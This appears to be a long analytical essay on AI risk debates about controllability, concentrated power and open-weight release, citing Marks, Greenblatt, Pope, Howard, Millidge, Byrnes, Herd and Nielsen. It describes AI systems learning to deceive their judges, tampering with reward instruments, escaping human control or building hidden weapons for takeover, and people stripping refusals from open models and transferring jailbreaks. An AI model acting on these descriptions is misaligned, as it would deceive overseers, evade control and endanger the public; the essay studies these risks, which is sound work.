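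Marks worried that training rewards whatever looks good to the people who judge it. As an AI becomes more capable, it may learn to introduce errors too subtle for them to spot, or to tamper with the instruments they rely on. This behavior could appear suddenly, because training can't reward a successful trick until the AI is capable of it. Or the AI might come to value the reward itself. If users press a thumbs-up button whenever they are happy, the goals "make the user happy" and "get the button pressed" both fit the training data perfectly. Marks saw no obvious reason for an AI that knows about the button to learn to make the user happy instead of getting the button pressed.

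Belrose and Pope's counting essay, published three months later, does not answer this objection. They argued against the idea that scheming would arise spontaneously, because neural networks have a strong tendency to learn what people intend. But in Marks's example, the training signal itself rewards deception. He wrote that "good priors won't save us" if the reward goes to answers that merely look good.

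Greenblatt pointed out that the essay does contain an argument about much more capable systems. Belrose and Pope reasoned that each generation of controllable AIs could help people control the next, and that this could go on indefinitely. Greenblatt thought the argument would succeed if each generation could ensure that its successor was really aligned. It might fail with a weaker kind of control, in which people monitor and restrict an AI well enough to prevent a catastrophe while still getting useful work out of it. If every AI smarter than a human were secretly disloyal and would turn on people once it had tasks they couldn't check, safeguards could keep the early generations harmless, but none of them could be trusted to supervise the next.

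Greenblatt still saw some hope in AIs of roughly human ability. They would be fast, cheap and easy to copy, and they could do much of the safety research. But he put the risk of catastrophe from such systems at about 15% on the default course, because developers would run enormous numbers of them at high speed. There might also be too little time for the research. He imagined that making the next step safe could require the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. He was somewhat optimistic that this could be done if the world could delay by one to three years at the critical moment. He wrote that a risk below 1% seemed too optimistic without a fuller explanation of how people would handle superhuman models.

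Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that AIs working on safety would be competing with equally fast AIs working on everything else, including more powerful AI. Greenblatt replied that the safety work could still finish first if a solution that works at any level of ability takes less effort than building an uncontrollable system, but nobody in the exchange claimed to know whether it does.

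Marks guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and he asked them for an argument beyond the feeling that developers could fix problems as they appeared. Pope's claim about the order of learning comes closest. If AIs reliably acquire human values before they acquire dangerous abilities, then the first system too clever to supervise will already share those values, and it can help with its successor. But this requires that the AI learn the values people actually hold, rather than a good imitation that pleases the judges, and that those values survive further training by people who can no longer tell the difference.

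## The case for open AI as a guard against concentrated power

If developers can reliably get AI to do what they want, a great deal depends on who the developers are. In his contribution to the September 2023 AI pause debate, Pope argued that people will find AI easy to control and explained why that could be bad for everyone who doesn't control it.

### From controllable AI to concentrated power

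Rich people today cannot buy a much better mind. They can hire clever employees, but employees have their own aims and rights, and even the cleverest is not vastly cleverer than a rival's employees. Pope described this as an "artificial" allocation of "universal basic intelligence" to everyone. He expected AI to end it, because governments, companies and wealthy individuals would be able to "directly convert money into extremely loyal intelligence". He thought this would change how wealth and power accumulate, and that people should be very wary of it.

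Pope expected a handful of large organizations to go on leading the development of the most powerful AI systems. AI becomes more capable when developers make the model bigger, train it for longer on more data, or let it use more computing power while it works. All of this costs money, so Pope concluded that one of the best strategies for building an extremely powerful AI is to be rich. He pointed out that OpenAI had changed from a pure non-profit to a "capped profit" company to raise the investment it needed.

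Pope then argued that AI makes possible societies more centralized than any before, and that a society probably doesn't recover once centralization passes a certain point. He said little about why, but a reason follows from his earlier steps. Past rulers needed soldiers, clerks and informers, and a regime could fall when enough of them refused to cooperate. A ruler whose clerks and informers were loyal AIs would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

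The argument is strongest for someone who agrees with Belrose and Pope that AI will be easy to control, because it would then be easy for bad rulers to control too. A would-be dictator couldn't rely on an AI that nobody can control. A single developer wouldn't necessarily win, since any rich actor can buy capability, and a dozen companies and governments with similar systems might hold each other in check. But that balance would protect the rivals better than it protects ordinary citizens, who would still depend on one of them for access.

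Nearly three years later, *All Watched Over* (2026) made much the same argument, based on the scale of AI systems. These systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres, whereas the computers of the 1970s were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described AGI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the essay asks whether the company or the AI itself would rule that country. The few who can afford such systems might capture all the economic value the systems produce. People might also hand over more and more control to AI to gain a military or economic advantage.

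Pope gave two examples of what powerful people might do with AI. In the first, the government of an unfree country could have AIs read everyone's messages and decide who should go to prison. Because AIs are cheap to run, these "CommisarGPTs", as he called them, could process most electronic communication. They could also cover much of what people say aloud, since nearly everyone owns a smartphone. He thought this probably didn't require an AI as capable as GPT-4. The remaining obstacles were collecting the messages and building enough infrastructure to process them.

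He feared a different threat in free countries where access to AI is very unequal. An attacker could build a proxy, an AI model tuned to imitate how a particular person learns and how their values change. The attacker would search for a sequence of inputs that changes the proxy's beliefs in the desired way, then arrange for the person to have the same sequence of experiences. This resembles known attacks on chatbots, in which an attacker develops a harmful prompt on a weaker model and then uses it on ChatGPT. Pope doubted that any language model of 2023 could imitate a person well enough, but he thought this was because nobody had built one for the purpose.

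The surveillance example is more convincing than the manipulation example because it needs only an AI that can classify text, whereas manipulation needs one that can predict how a particular person will change. Pope acknowledged in a footnote that the attacks on ChatGPT target a fixed model, while people keep learning, so the analogy is loose.

The following month, Pope debated Liron Shapira, who put the chance of doom by 2040 at about 50%. In the transcript, Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, Pope gave his own figure as 4%, higher than the 1% he and Belrose published a few weeks later. He worried less about evil capitalists or dictators than about the growth of bureaucracy. He thought bureaucracy had not intruded further into people's lives because officials find it inconvenient to monitor large numbers of people and check whether they have followed the rules. Language models are very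 good at handling forms, so they could remove much of that inconvenience.

### What Pope wanted from regulation

Pope thought AI regulation might reduce centralization on average, because countries that are behind in AI will probably regulate it less strictly. His exception was China, which was ahead of most Western countries, very optimistic about AI, authoritarian and already powerful. He wrote that a pause affecting all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce centralization, because others could catch up, while a pause affecting only half of them would probably increase it, because the other half could pull further ahead. He guessed that slower progress in hardware would also reduce centralization, since large organizations benefit most from more computing power.

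Pope objected to giving officials broad discretion. He asked readers to imagine that the government had received the power to cut off any individual computer when ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, was new. That power might have seemed minor then, but it would later have become a dangerous tool of censorship. He saw the same danger in a panel that had to approve every new use of AI and could refuse because it found the purpose inappropriate or feared for people's jobs. He thought every political faction would want to control such a panel, and that the panel would have a strong incentive never to recognize a solution to the alignment problem, since its importance would depend on the problem remaining unsolved. He preferred a panel that could refuse only for specific safety reasons, which the law would define as narrowly and objectively as possible.

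Pope ended with six aims for policy. He wanted a "right to refuse simulation", to prevent the most extreme forms of targeted manipulation. He wanted countries to forbid their governments from using AI for mass censorship or control, and to oppose such uses abroad. He wanted oversight and appeals to stop anyone from using AI regulation for political purposes, and a special office to advise on how policies could support individual autonomy. His remaining aim, the closest to the question of open AI, was to prevent long-lasting, extreme gaps between the AI available to the general public and the AI available only to the wealthy, political elites and security services.

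### Wide access and open weights

None of these aims requires developers to publish their models' weights, and Pope did not discuss open-source AI in the essay. He argued for wide access, which a company can provide by letting everyone use its best model through a website while keeping the weights private.

Pope's main reason for hope also depends on access rather than open release. He credited the writer Noah Smith with the observation that AIs cost far less to run than to train. Once an AI has learned a skill, providing it to another person costs very little, so the powerful gain less from their ability to hire scarce experts. Pope called this an "extremely good point" and expected it to be one of the most significant brakes on centralization. It applies equally to a closed model that a company sells cheaply to everybody. He was less impressed by the prediction that small, specialized models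 would beat large central ones. He thought such models would amount to normal software, whose effects had been mixed but had somewhat favoured centralization.

The case for wide access supports open weights only if access through a company isn't secure. An episode from 2026 supports that premise. Anthropic had a policy that could silently degrade some of its AI's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Many researchers objected to changing the model's behaviour without users' knowledge, and Anthropic reversed the policy. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He argued that an institution that controls access to frontier AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor, even if thoughtful people run it.

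Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, called the likely result "digital feudalism", in which users would depend on digital services that they could not meaningfully inspect, adapt or control. He concluded that frontier models themselves should be open, which goes further than Pope's essay.

Open weights solve the problem that Konwinski described, because a company can't withdraw or secretly alter a copy that is already on someone else's computer. They don't solve Pope's surveillance problem and could make it worse. A government that couldn't train a capable model could download one and use it to read its citizens' messages, and Pope estimated that the model wouldn't have to be very good. Open weights may help more against manipulation, because a person with a trustworthy AI of their own could ask it to look for signs of manipulation in what they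 read, although Pope did not suggest this.

A participant in an online discussion similarly criticized arguments that confuse the downsides of centralization with the downsides of banning open source. The participant also said that a law could effectively ban open source without doing so explicitly, by making developers absolutely liable for any harm caused with their models, since developers can't control how others use weights they have released.

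### Howard's argument for opening the most powerful models

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued directly for making frontier AI open. No reliable source connects him with Belrose and Pope's group. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) responded to the white paper "Frontier AI Regulation", many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. The white paper proposed safety standards for frontier models and an authority to enforce them, possibly by licensing the models' deployment and even their development.

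Howard compared a general-purpose AI model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. A regulator who insists that a model be guaranteed safe therefore has to keep it from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company still have the full model and can study it, modify its weights, and use it to build a better one, so their lead keeps growing. If AI becomes extremely powerful, Howard argued, such groups could become more powerful than any state, and large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

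He did not expect restrictions to keep the weights secret, because they are only a list of numbers that someone could obtain through blackmail, bribery or theft and then copy for free. Large companies and governments could also train their own model for the $100 million or so that he thought GPT-4 had cost. So the rules would keep powerful AI from law-abiding people without much money, but not from people who were rich or willing to break the law. He added that the licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world, since it would decide who could build the most powerful technology.

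These claims don't fit together perfectly. If weights leak so easily that people can find them on the darknet, a few companies won't keep full access to themselves for long, and each group that has it will have less power over the others. Howard could reply that every group with access would still have an advantage over people who obey the law. This is a good reason to worry about badly enforced secrecy, which is a different concern from a handful of companies ruling everyone else.

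Howard also argued that governments couldn't enforce limits on computing power without surveillance of personal computers, because gamers all over the world could combine their machines to train a model. He cited Folding@Home and SETI@Home, which used volunteers' computers for scientific calculations. Those projects show that many people will lend their computers to a cause they like, but not that computers connected over the internet can train a frontier model, because training is much harder to divide into separate pieces than those calculations.

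Howard's alternative was to regulate the use of AI rather than its development. People who did harm with AI would be liable for it. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would require safety checks first. If criminals could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, he thought governments should secure the printers, which would be a big job but much smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. He argued that a model only calculates numbers and can do no harm until someone uses it. Even if that is true, once a model's weights are public, regulators would have to monitor everyone who might use it.

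Howard's broader argument relied on trust in ordinary people. Enlightenment thinkers had asked what would happen if everyone got an education or the vote, and Howard asked the same about "the full power of AI". He thought some people would misuse it but most would use it to create and protect, and that society would be safer if the world's best experts on cyber-security and bioweapons could all work with the most powerful models. He conceded that open source was not a complete solution.

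The comparison with the vote is a useful reminder of how often elites have been wrong to fear everyone else. It is weaker evidence that open AGI would be safe, because one foolish or malicious voter can do very little harm alone. The dispute between Howard and his opponents is over whether one person with an AGI could do a great deal of harm.

### Belrose on pauses and openness

Belrose also worried about concentrated power in her contribution to the pause debate, *AI pause will likely backfire*, although she didn't discuss open models there. She feared a "fast takeoff", in which one AI or a handful suddenly become much more capable and gain immense power. Developers align an AI by observing its behaviour, correcting it and observing it again. When progress is gradual, they have time to do this and can use well-tested AIs to help align the next ones. After a sudden jump, the new AI would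 be much smarter than its developers and all the AIs they trust put together. Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

She expected computing power to build up during a pause, because most proposals would let companies go on improving their chips, and this buildup could cause such a jump. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, AI would become at least 16 times faster in ten years and 256 times faster in twenty. Lifting the pause gradually would soften the jump, but she doubted that politicians would manage it.

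In a note at the top of the essay, Belrose gave a separate objection to a global pause. She thought that nobody was likely to be able to establish one, and that even if they did, the institutions enforcing it would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny, which she regarded as an existential risk in itself. For details, she referred readers to Pope and to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate, who had written about the possibility that a pause might never end.

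Pope's essay only partly supports Belrose's argument that a pause could concentrate power. Belrose thought any pause that governments were likely to adopt could do so very suddenly, whereas Pope thought a pause that affected all the leading laboratories equally would very likely reduce centralization. They had somewhat different pauses in mind, since Belrose assumed that some countries would refuse to join and that chips would keep improving.

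Belrose's argument doesn't require open weights either. A company could keep its models secret and still improve them gradually, with plenty of time to correct mistakes. The argument would support openness only if publishing weights also helped other developers stay close behind the leader, so that nobody got a sudden advantage. That is plausible, but she didn't say it in the essay.

There is little public record of her views on open models. In her January 2024 interview for NonZero Newsletter, she and Wright spent a little over four minutes on why she supports open-source AI. In their second interview, *Interpreting AI's Acceleration*, they spent about thirteen minutes on openness and six on authoritarianism. The podcast directory Metacast dates that interview to 19 February 2025, which supports the later of its two possible dates. Its segment titles include no conclusion or reference to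 AGI. The outline of her long podcast interview from November 2024 has no segment on open models.

Other people have sometimes answered for Belrose where she has not. When von Wendt criticized the name "AI Optimism", another participant replied that Belrose and Pope expected AI to do good and wanted policies such as open-sourcing to reflect that. The reply may well be right about Belrose, but it goes beyond what Pope wrote in the pause debate and doesn't distinguish today's models from an AGI.

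### Open models as a tool of safety research

People can also support open models because they may make AI safer, a reason that has little to do with politics. In *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2023) argued that almost every open release until then had probably helped make AI safer. He expected the solution to alignment to come from experiments rather than a theoretical breakthrough, and many of those experiments require reading or changing a model's weights.

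Millidge estimated that even the largest laboratories each had at most about 50 people working on alignment and interpretability, or a few hundred in total. Universities and the open-source community had far more people who could contribute. They might be less productive individually, but he thought they would explore a wider range of ideas, since laboratories organize their research in large teams and follow each other closely.

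To show what was at stake, he imagined a 2019 ban on releasing any more large models. The last open language model would have been BERT, an early Google model. Researchers could still have studied it and older image-recognition networks, but they would have lost nearly all the recent interpretability research on large language models, most of which used GPT-2 and Meta's Llama. They would also have lost the RLHF experiments that followed Llama's release eight months before he wrote. Until then, RLHF work had taken place almost entirely inside the big laboratories.

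EleutherAI also publishes its models so that safety researchers can study their inner workings. Nobody could have done Belrose's work on the tuned lens, for example, through an ordinary chat window. One needn't be an optimist to favour openness. EleutherAI itself was especially worried about catastrophic risks, and its co-founders later launched Conjecture, an alignment company.

One objection is that open models help people make AI more powerful as well as safer. Millidge replied that alignment research depends on open models more than capabilities work does. A company can build most products by sending requests to someone else's closed model, and it has a financial reason to train its own large models. But almost nobody can align a model without access to its internals, so restricting open models would slow alignment more than capabilities.

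Millidge's argument assumes that alignment and capabilities research are different enough for open release to favour one of them. That is hard to reconcile with Belrose's argument against a pause, in which she said the two were almost inseparable. If she is right, the thousands of people experimenting with open models must also be advancing capabilities, whether they intend to or not.

Millidge also considered the objection that open release helps people find a model's undiscovered dangerous abilities sooner. He thought people would eventually find them anyway, so the real mistake was creating such a model. But a delay can still help if defenders use it to prepare, and Millidge himself wrote that open models would become dangerous if they approached the frontier while they had many undiscovered abilities.

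Even if safety researchers need a model's weights, that alone doesn't justify giving them to everyone, because a laboratory could let selected outsiders study the model's internals on the laboratory's computers. The main reply open to Millidge is that much of the value comes from the many students and hobbyists whom no selection committee would think to invite. This is a strong argument for releasing models that are not very dangerous, which are the kind he was defending.

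### From today's models to AGI

Millidge said his opinion depended on open models remaining well behind those of the leading laboratories. He thought open-source AI would become harmful on balance if open models outcompeted the best closed ones and advanced the frontier themselves, or if open-source developers released code for capable agents that could escape their users and survive independently on the internet. He thought the risks would then be extremely obvious and should be controlled directly.

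An open AGI could easily meet the second condition, and it would also meet the first if it were the best AI available. Millidge's case for openness therefore covers only the models of 2023 and their moderately better successors. His starting assumption may already be out of date. In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Oxide and Friends* that Kimi K3 had shown that open-weight models "can stand toe-to-toe with proprietary frontier ones". If so, Millidge's conclusion about the models of 2023 doesn't automatically apply to today's open models.

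One of Millidge's arguments does extend to AGI. Some people object that open models would make it harder for a single aligned AI to gain control of the world. Millidge agreed that they would, but thought this was a good thing. He argued that a world under one AI would be safe only if the company that built it was extremely competent and had chosen values that really benefited humanity, and he was sceptical that this would happen. But he also expected progress to be slow enough that nobody would gain a decisive advantage, in which case open release isn't needed to prevent one.

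*Some thoughts on open-source AI* similarly distinguishes between the near and distant future. It recommends a strong presumption in favour of open source, which has driven technical progress for decades and has been valuable for alignment. In the long term, however, it predicts that AI will speed up science and produce many new weapons of mass destruction, while human bodies remain about as vulnerable as they are now.

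Howard's argument applies to AGI. He focused on the case in which AI keeps improving until it becomes the most powerful technology in history, and he still wanted people to consider opening it. But he also believed that society had time to learn, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Someone who expects AGI within a few years can accept his warning about concentrated power and still doubt that the public and its institutions will adapt in time.

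Pope came closest to the question of open AGI in the audience discussion after his debate with Shapira. A listener asked how anyone could stop people from building a misaligned AGI once an aligned one existed. Pope answered that computing power gives an AI superpowers and misalignment doesn't. He said that someone with a million times more computing power than an opponent, and much better AI research, could find inputs that made the opponent's AI "go completely insane". He expected the majority, who don't want to die, to put vastly more computing power into aligned AIs, which would overwhelm a lone troublemaker.

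The answer would be reassuring about an open AGI if it were right and if the troublemaker had to fight other AIs rather than, say, release a pathogen. But it weakens the political case for openness. If computing power decides who wins, a citizen with the same AGI as a government but a millionth of its computing power is in no better position than the troublemaker.

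## The case against letting anyone run an AGI

Pope expected a lone troublemaker with an AGI to lose to a majority with vastly more computing power. Critics of open AGI doubt that the majority would get the chance to respond. The danger remains even if the optimists are right that AI is easy to control, because an AGI that reliably does what its user wants will help a terrorist as readily as it helps a doctor.

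### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, ban a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with copies that other people have downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) calls open release "one-directional" because a developer can release a model's weights at any time but can never recall them. Even so, the paper begins with a long account of the benefits of openness, and some of its authors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that has released open models.

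Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues point out that only one person has to do this, because they can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. According to *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025), Esvelt concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. His experiment is good evidence that refusals are cheap to remove, but it doesn't show how much the altered model adds to what a determined person could already find out.

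A business that adapts an open model to its own work may also weaken the model's safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, harmless training data weakened a model's safety training. If thousands of products depend on the same open model, they also share its flaws. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

Pope argued, in discussing jailbreaks, that a model usually does what the last person to work on it wanted. If that is true of an open AGI, the last person could be anyone with a copy, and the developer could never work on that copy again.

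Mistakes are more serious when a model is open because its release can't be undone, though this alone isn't enough reason to keep a model closed, since nobody can recall a published textbook either. A developer who releases a model and learns a year later that it can design a pathogen has no remedy, whereas waiting a year to release a model that turns out to be safe deprives people of a year's benefits. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, where monitoring and restricted access can reduce the risk.

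Two of their other judgements are more reassuring. They think well-resourced groups are the main misuse danger from frontier open models, because running and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise. They also leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Both judgements are about the models of 2026. The first will hold only while the best open models remain expensive to run, and Byrnes gave a reason to doubt that the second would hold for AGI.

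### Takeover when control is easy

Byrnes accepted, for the sake of argument, that there is an easy technical way to control AI, but still thought a catastrophic takeover was likely. He asked readers to imagine an AI that badly wants something to happen in the world, as a person might want to get out of debt, and that can plan ahead and invent new tools to achieve it. If that desire is stronger than the AI's habits of obedience, and the AI is capable enough, he expected it to escape human control permanently. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to reach if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The control method would not help, because the person who built this AI didn't use it.

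Byrnes gave several reasons why someone might build one. Some people who badly want something, such as better solar cells or victory in a war, will reason that the best way to get it is to build an AI that wants it too. Others will feel it is unethical to create only servants with no aspirations of their own. Some will trust a guardrail that doesn't work. A few people regard AI as the next step of evolution and would accept human extinction, and others do things just to see what happens. His example of the last motive was ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone had instructed to destroy humanity.

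Most of the people on this list are not terrorists, so a licensing scheme that kept AGI from known extremists would still leave it available to the ambitious engineer and the person who thinks AIs deserve freedom.

Byrnes did not aim his argument at open models, and a company could also build a power-seeking AI, but open release greatly increases the number of people who could. Nobody knows how many people with full access to an AGI would set it loose in this way, but suppose it is one in a million. The chance that at least one person does it is then about 0.01% if a hundred people have access, and above 99.99% if ten million do. A company that serves ten million customers through a website faces the same odds that someone will try, but it can refuse the request and close the account.

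An attempted takeover might fail, however. Byrnes expected a future with both well-supervised AIs and ruthless ones, and he thought the outcome would depend on regulation and on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending takes fewer resources and is more effective. He leaned towards thinking humanity would not survive, and he referred readers to his earlier essay "What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?". Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) describes that essay as focused on vicious attacks by misaligned AGIs before society has strengthened its defences, especially attempts to set off a full nuclear exchange.

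The nuclear example is a serious problem for Pope's argument about computing power. An AI that tricks governments into firing existing missiles doesn't have to defeat the majority's AIs, and a million times more computing power is of little use after the missiles have landed. But the example assumes that an AI could cause a nuclear exchange, which nuclear powers already have strong reasons to prevent. Byrnes admitted that there was a lot of uncertainty and that reasonable people could disagree, but he didn't think the uncertainty was compatible with a 1% risk.

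### The spread of obedient AGIs

Herd worked on alignment and thought people could solve it, at least in the sense of building an AGI that follows its owner's instructions. He expected the first AGIs to work this way, partly because the people in charge of AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone else's. He was unsure whether he wanted to keep helping before he had worked out what would happen next.

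Herd's argument begins with the "pivotal act", an action by the first owners of an AGI that stops anyone else from building one. If AI improves fairly slowly, the first AGI would have to do this by hacking rival projects to sabotage them, then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners may lack the nerve to try. If nobody performs a pivotal act, AGIs spread to more owners and eventually become able to improve themselves. Sooner or later, one owner tells an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, grow more intelligent and develop weapons until it finds one that will work. Herd thought the first to do this would probably win, since "it's harder to stop explosions than to set them off by surprise".

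Herd called this a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever they do, although everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. When the game is repeated, fear of retaliation can keep players cooperating, but Herd's version has only one round because the loser gets no chance to retaliate. The comparison is not exact, because someone who would rather live in peace than rule the world has no reason to attack if everyone else can be trusted to wait. But a single owner who prefers to rule would ruin that trust, and Herd feared that the worst people would attack first because decent people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

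One commenter saw a contradiction in claiming both that the first attacker wins and that a pivotal act is too difficult. The commenter argued that a pivotal act is a successful first attack, so if the first attacker wins, a pivotal act must be feasible. If it is too difficult, the first attacker can't stop others from building an AGI and displacing the attacker. Herd agreed that the same abilities would allow a winning first attack and a pivotal act. He replied that the act might be possible but bloody, so that good people would put it off and a worse person would carry it out.

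He considered several solutions. A few owners with similar values could act together. Nuclear deterrence has worked so far, though among only nine countries. AGIs could watch everyone on behalf of a loose coalition, perhaps using encryption that preserves some privacy, but he didn't know whether that was possible. After two days of discussion, he thought people might survive for a while with a handful of AGIs controlled by a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AGIs invented better ways to cooperate. He came to expect that the first groups with AGI would try a pivotal act before AGI spread, and he hoped they would declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits and use as little force as possible.

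Open release would expand AGI ownership from a handful of owners to anyone with suitable hardware, the situation Herd most wanted to avoid. But his solution requires a small group to ban everyone else from having AGI and to use its own AGI to enforce the ban. Belrose and Pope consider the tyranny this could lead to a major danger in itself.

Herd also cites a more systematic argument by Eli Tyre, who thought a pre-emptive act would be necessary if some form of conflict favours the attacker, or the more intelligent side, and someone can develop it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thought these conditions were likely because attackers choose the form of attack, so defenders who are safe from many kinds of weapon could still lose to a new one.

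Herd's plan has to be carried out "quietly", which would be hard for an ordinary person with an open AGI. That person would have a copy of the model but no hidden factory, and would have to acquire land, machines and energy without being noticed by governments running many more copies of the same AGI. Herd's story is therefore more convincing about a secretive state or a rich company than about a lone user. A lone user would be dangerous if a cheap weapon existed that required very little industry.

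### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen thought someone was likely to discover such a weapon. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024), he defined a "recipe for ruin" as a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that would let an individual or small group with typical education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. He expected artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual tasks, to speed up the discovery. AGI is less capable than ASI, but an AGI that scientists can copy and run in large numbers might have some of the same effect.

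Nielsen's main example of a group that might use such a recipe was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to Nielsen, the police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but the cult's attacks killed only dozens. He considered Aum more competent than many other groups that wanted to end the world, and feared that ASI would "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

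Companies can train their AIs to refuse such people, but Nielsen thought refusals were unstable for a more basic reason than that retraining can remove them. Understanding the world as deeply as possible is a clear goal for an AI, but withholding dangerous truths requires people to agree on which truths are dangerous, and they won't. Armies will draw the line differently from consumer companies, and so will many open-source developers. The same knowledge is often both useful and destructive. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped to produce modern materials and nuclear weapons.

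He therefore objected to treating control as the main question about AI safety. An obedient ASI could do enormous harm for a dictator or a cult, so people who find a robot rebellion implausible still have reason to fear ASI. In a postscript, he called confusing control of ASI with safety from it "a kind of AI control fallacy". This is the most direct challenge to Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate, because he doesn't dispute anything they say about gradient descent.

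The argument also applies to closed AI. If a company lets millions of scientists use its ASI through a website, they will still make discoveries sooner, and one of them might publish a recipe for ruin by mistake. Closed access can still help, since the company may notice a suspicious project and refuse to continue. Nielsen also mentioned mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Scientists who had been working towards them recently published a warning and gave up the work. Such restraint is possible while a dangerous project needs a small community of experts who talk to each other. It would be much harder if anyone could do the research alone with an AGI.

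Nielsen asked people working on safety whether their work made AI companies more powerful or built capacity elsewhere in society, especially in governance and defence. He nearly always favoured the second, and he didn't conclude that a few companies should control AI. He admitted that he had no proof that recipes for ruin exist, which was the weakest part of his case. He thought people's opinions on this depended largely on their training, with physicists and chemists more inclined than economists to suspect hidden dangers in nature. Whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on the circumstances in which it appears. A pathogen that devastates one population may not harm another with the right immunity, and a missile shield is more useful if it is built before the missiles are.

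### What an open model adds

Defenders of open models often reply with the test of marginal risk. The test asks how much harm people could do with the new model, and subtracts the harm they could do with what they already have:

marginal risk of a release = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if the developer does not

Publishing a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same explanation is in any university library. To show that a model adds risk, an experiment has to compare what people achieve with it to what they would have achieved without it. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected that the evidence that open models would help bioterrorists lacked a proper comparison. The same doubt applies to Esvelt's result, because although retraining makes a model more helpful, people might do just as well with a search engine and enough time.

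The answer also depends on which alternatives the model is compared with. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. But the open models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, which were already free to download, performed about as well. By the marginal-risk test, releasing gpt-oss-120b therefore added very little risk on this task.

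That reasoning is correct for each release but misleading when applied to a series of them. Each developer can truthfully say that its new model is only slightly better than the last open one, even though the releases together take the public from a harmless chatbot to an expert assistant. The best models in OpenAI's comparison were already within five percentage points of its estimate for human experts. The first open AGI might also be a large step beyond its predecessors, in which case the test would count against releasing it.

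*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends an audit of whom withholding the weights would delay and how much power a release would give them. This is more useful than a single figure for "risk". A government that can train its own model loses little when a company keeps its weights private, whereas a small cult might lose a great deal. If a similar open model is only months away, withholding the weights delays access only by those months, which is worthwhile if someone uses them to prepare. The paper notes that the second public draft of guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, also recommends that developers consider marginal risk and test for dangers in each domain separately.

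So far, the evidence of harm from AI is much stronger in crime than in biology. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that misuse incidents are rising rapidly, with strong evidence on cyberattacks and fraud. For biological misuse, it cites a warning from international experts that AI is lowering the expertise required. The incident counts don't separate open models from closed ones, so we can't use them to measure how much harm open release has added.

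### A trial with novices

The best experiment on biological misuse did include a control group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading language models. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals and safety training but no protocols, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used an AI.

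The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers arranged for them to run without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This makes the trial more relevant to open models, since someone with the weights can remove such safeguards.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, but in the main analysis even this gap could plausibly have been due to chance. Averaged over each whole group, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. They also tended to complete more steps of each task before failing.

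Hong and colleagues then pooled the results in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

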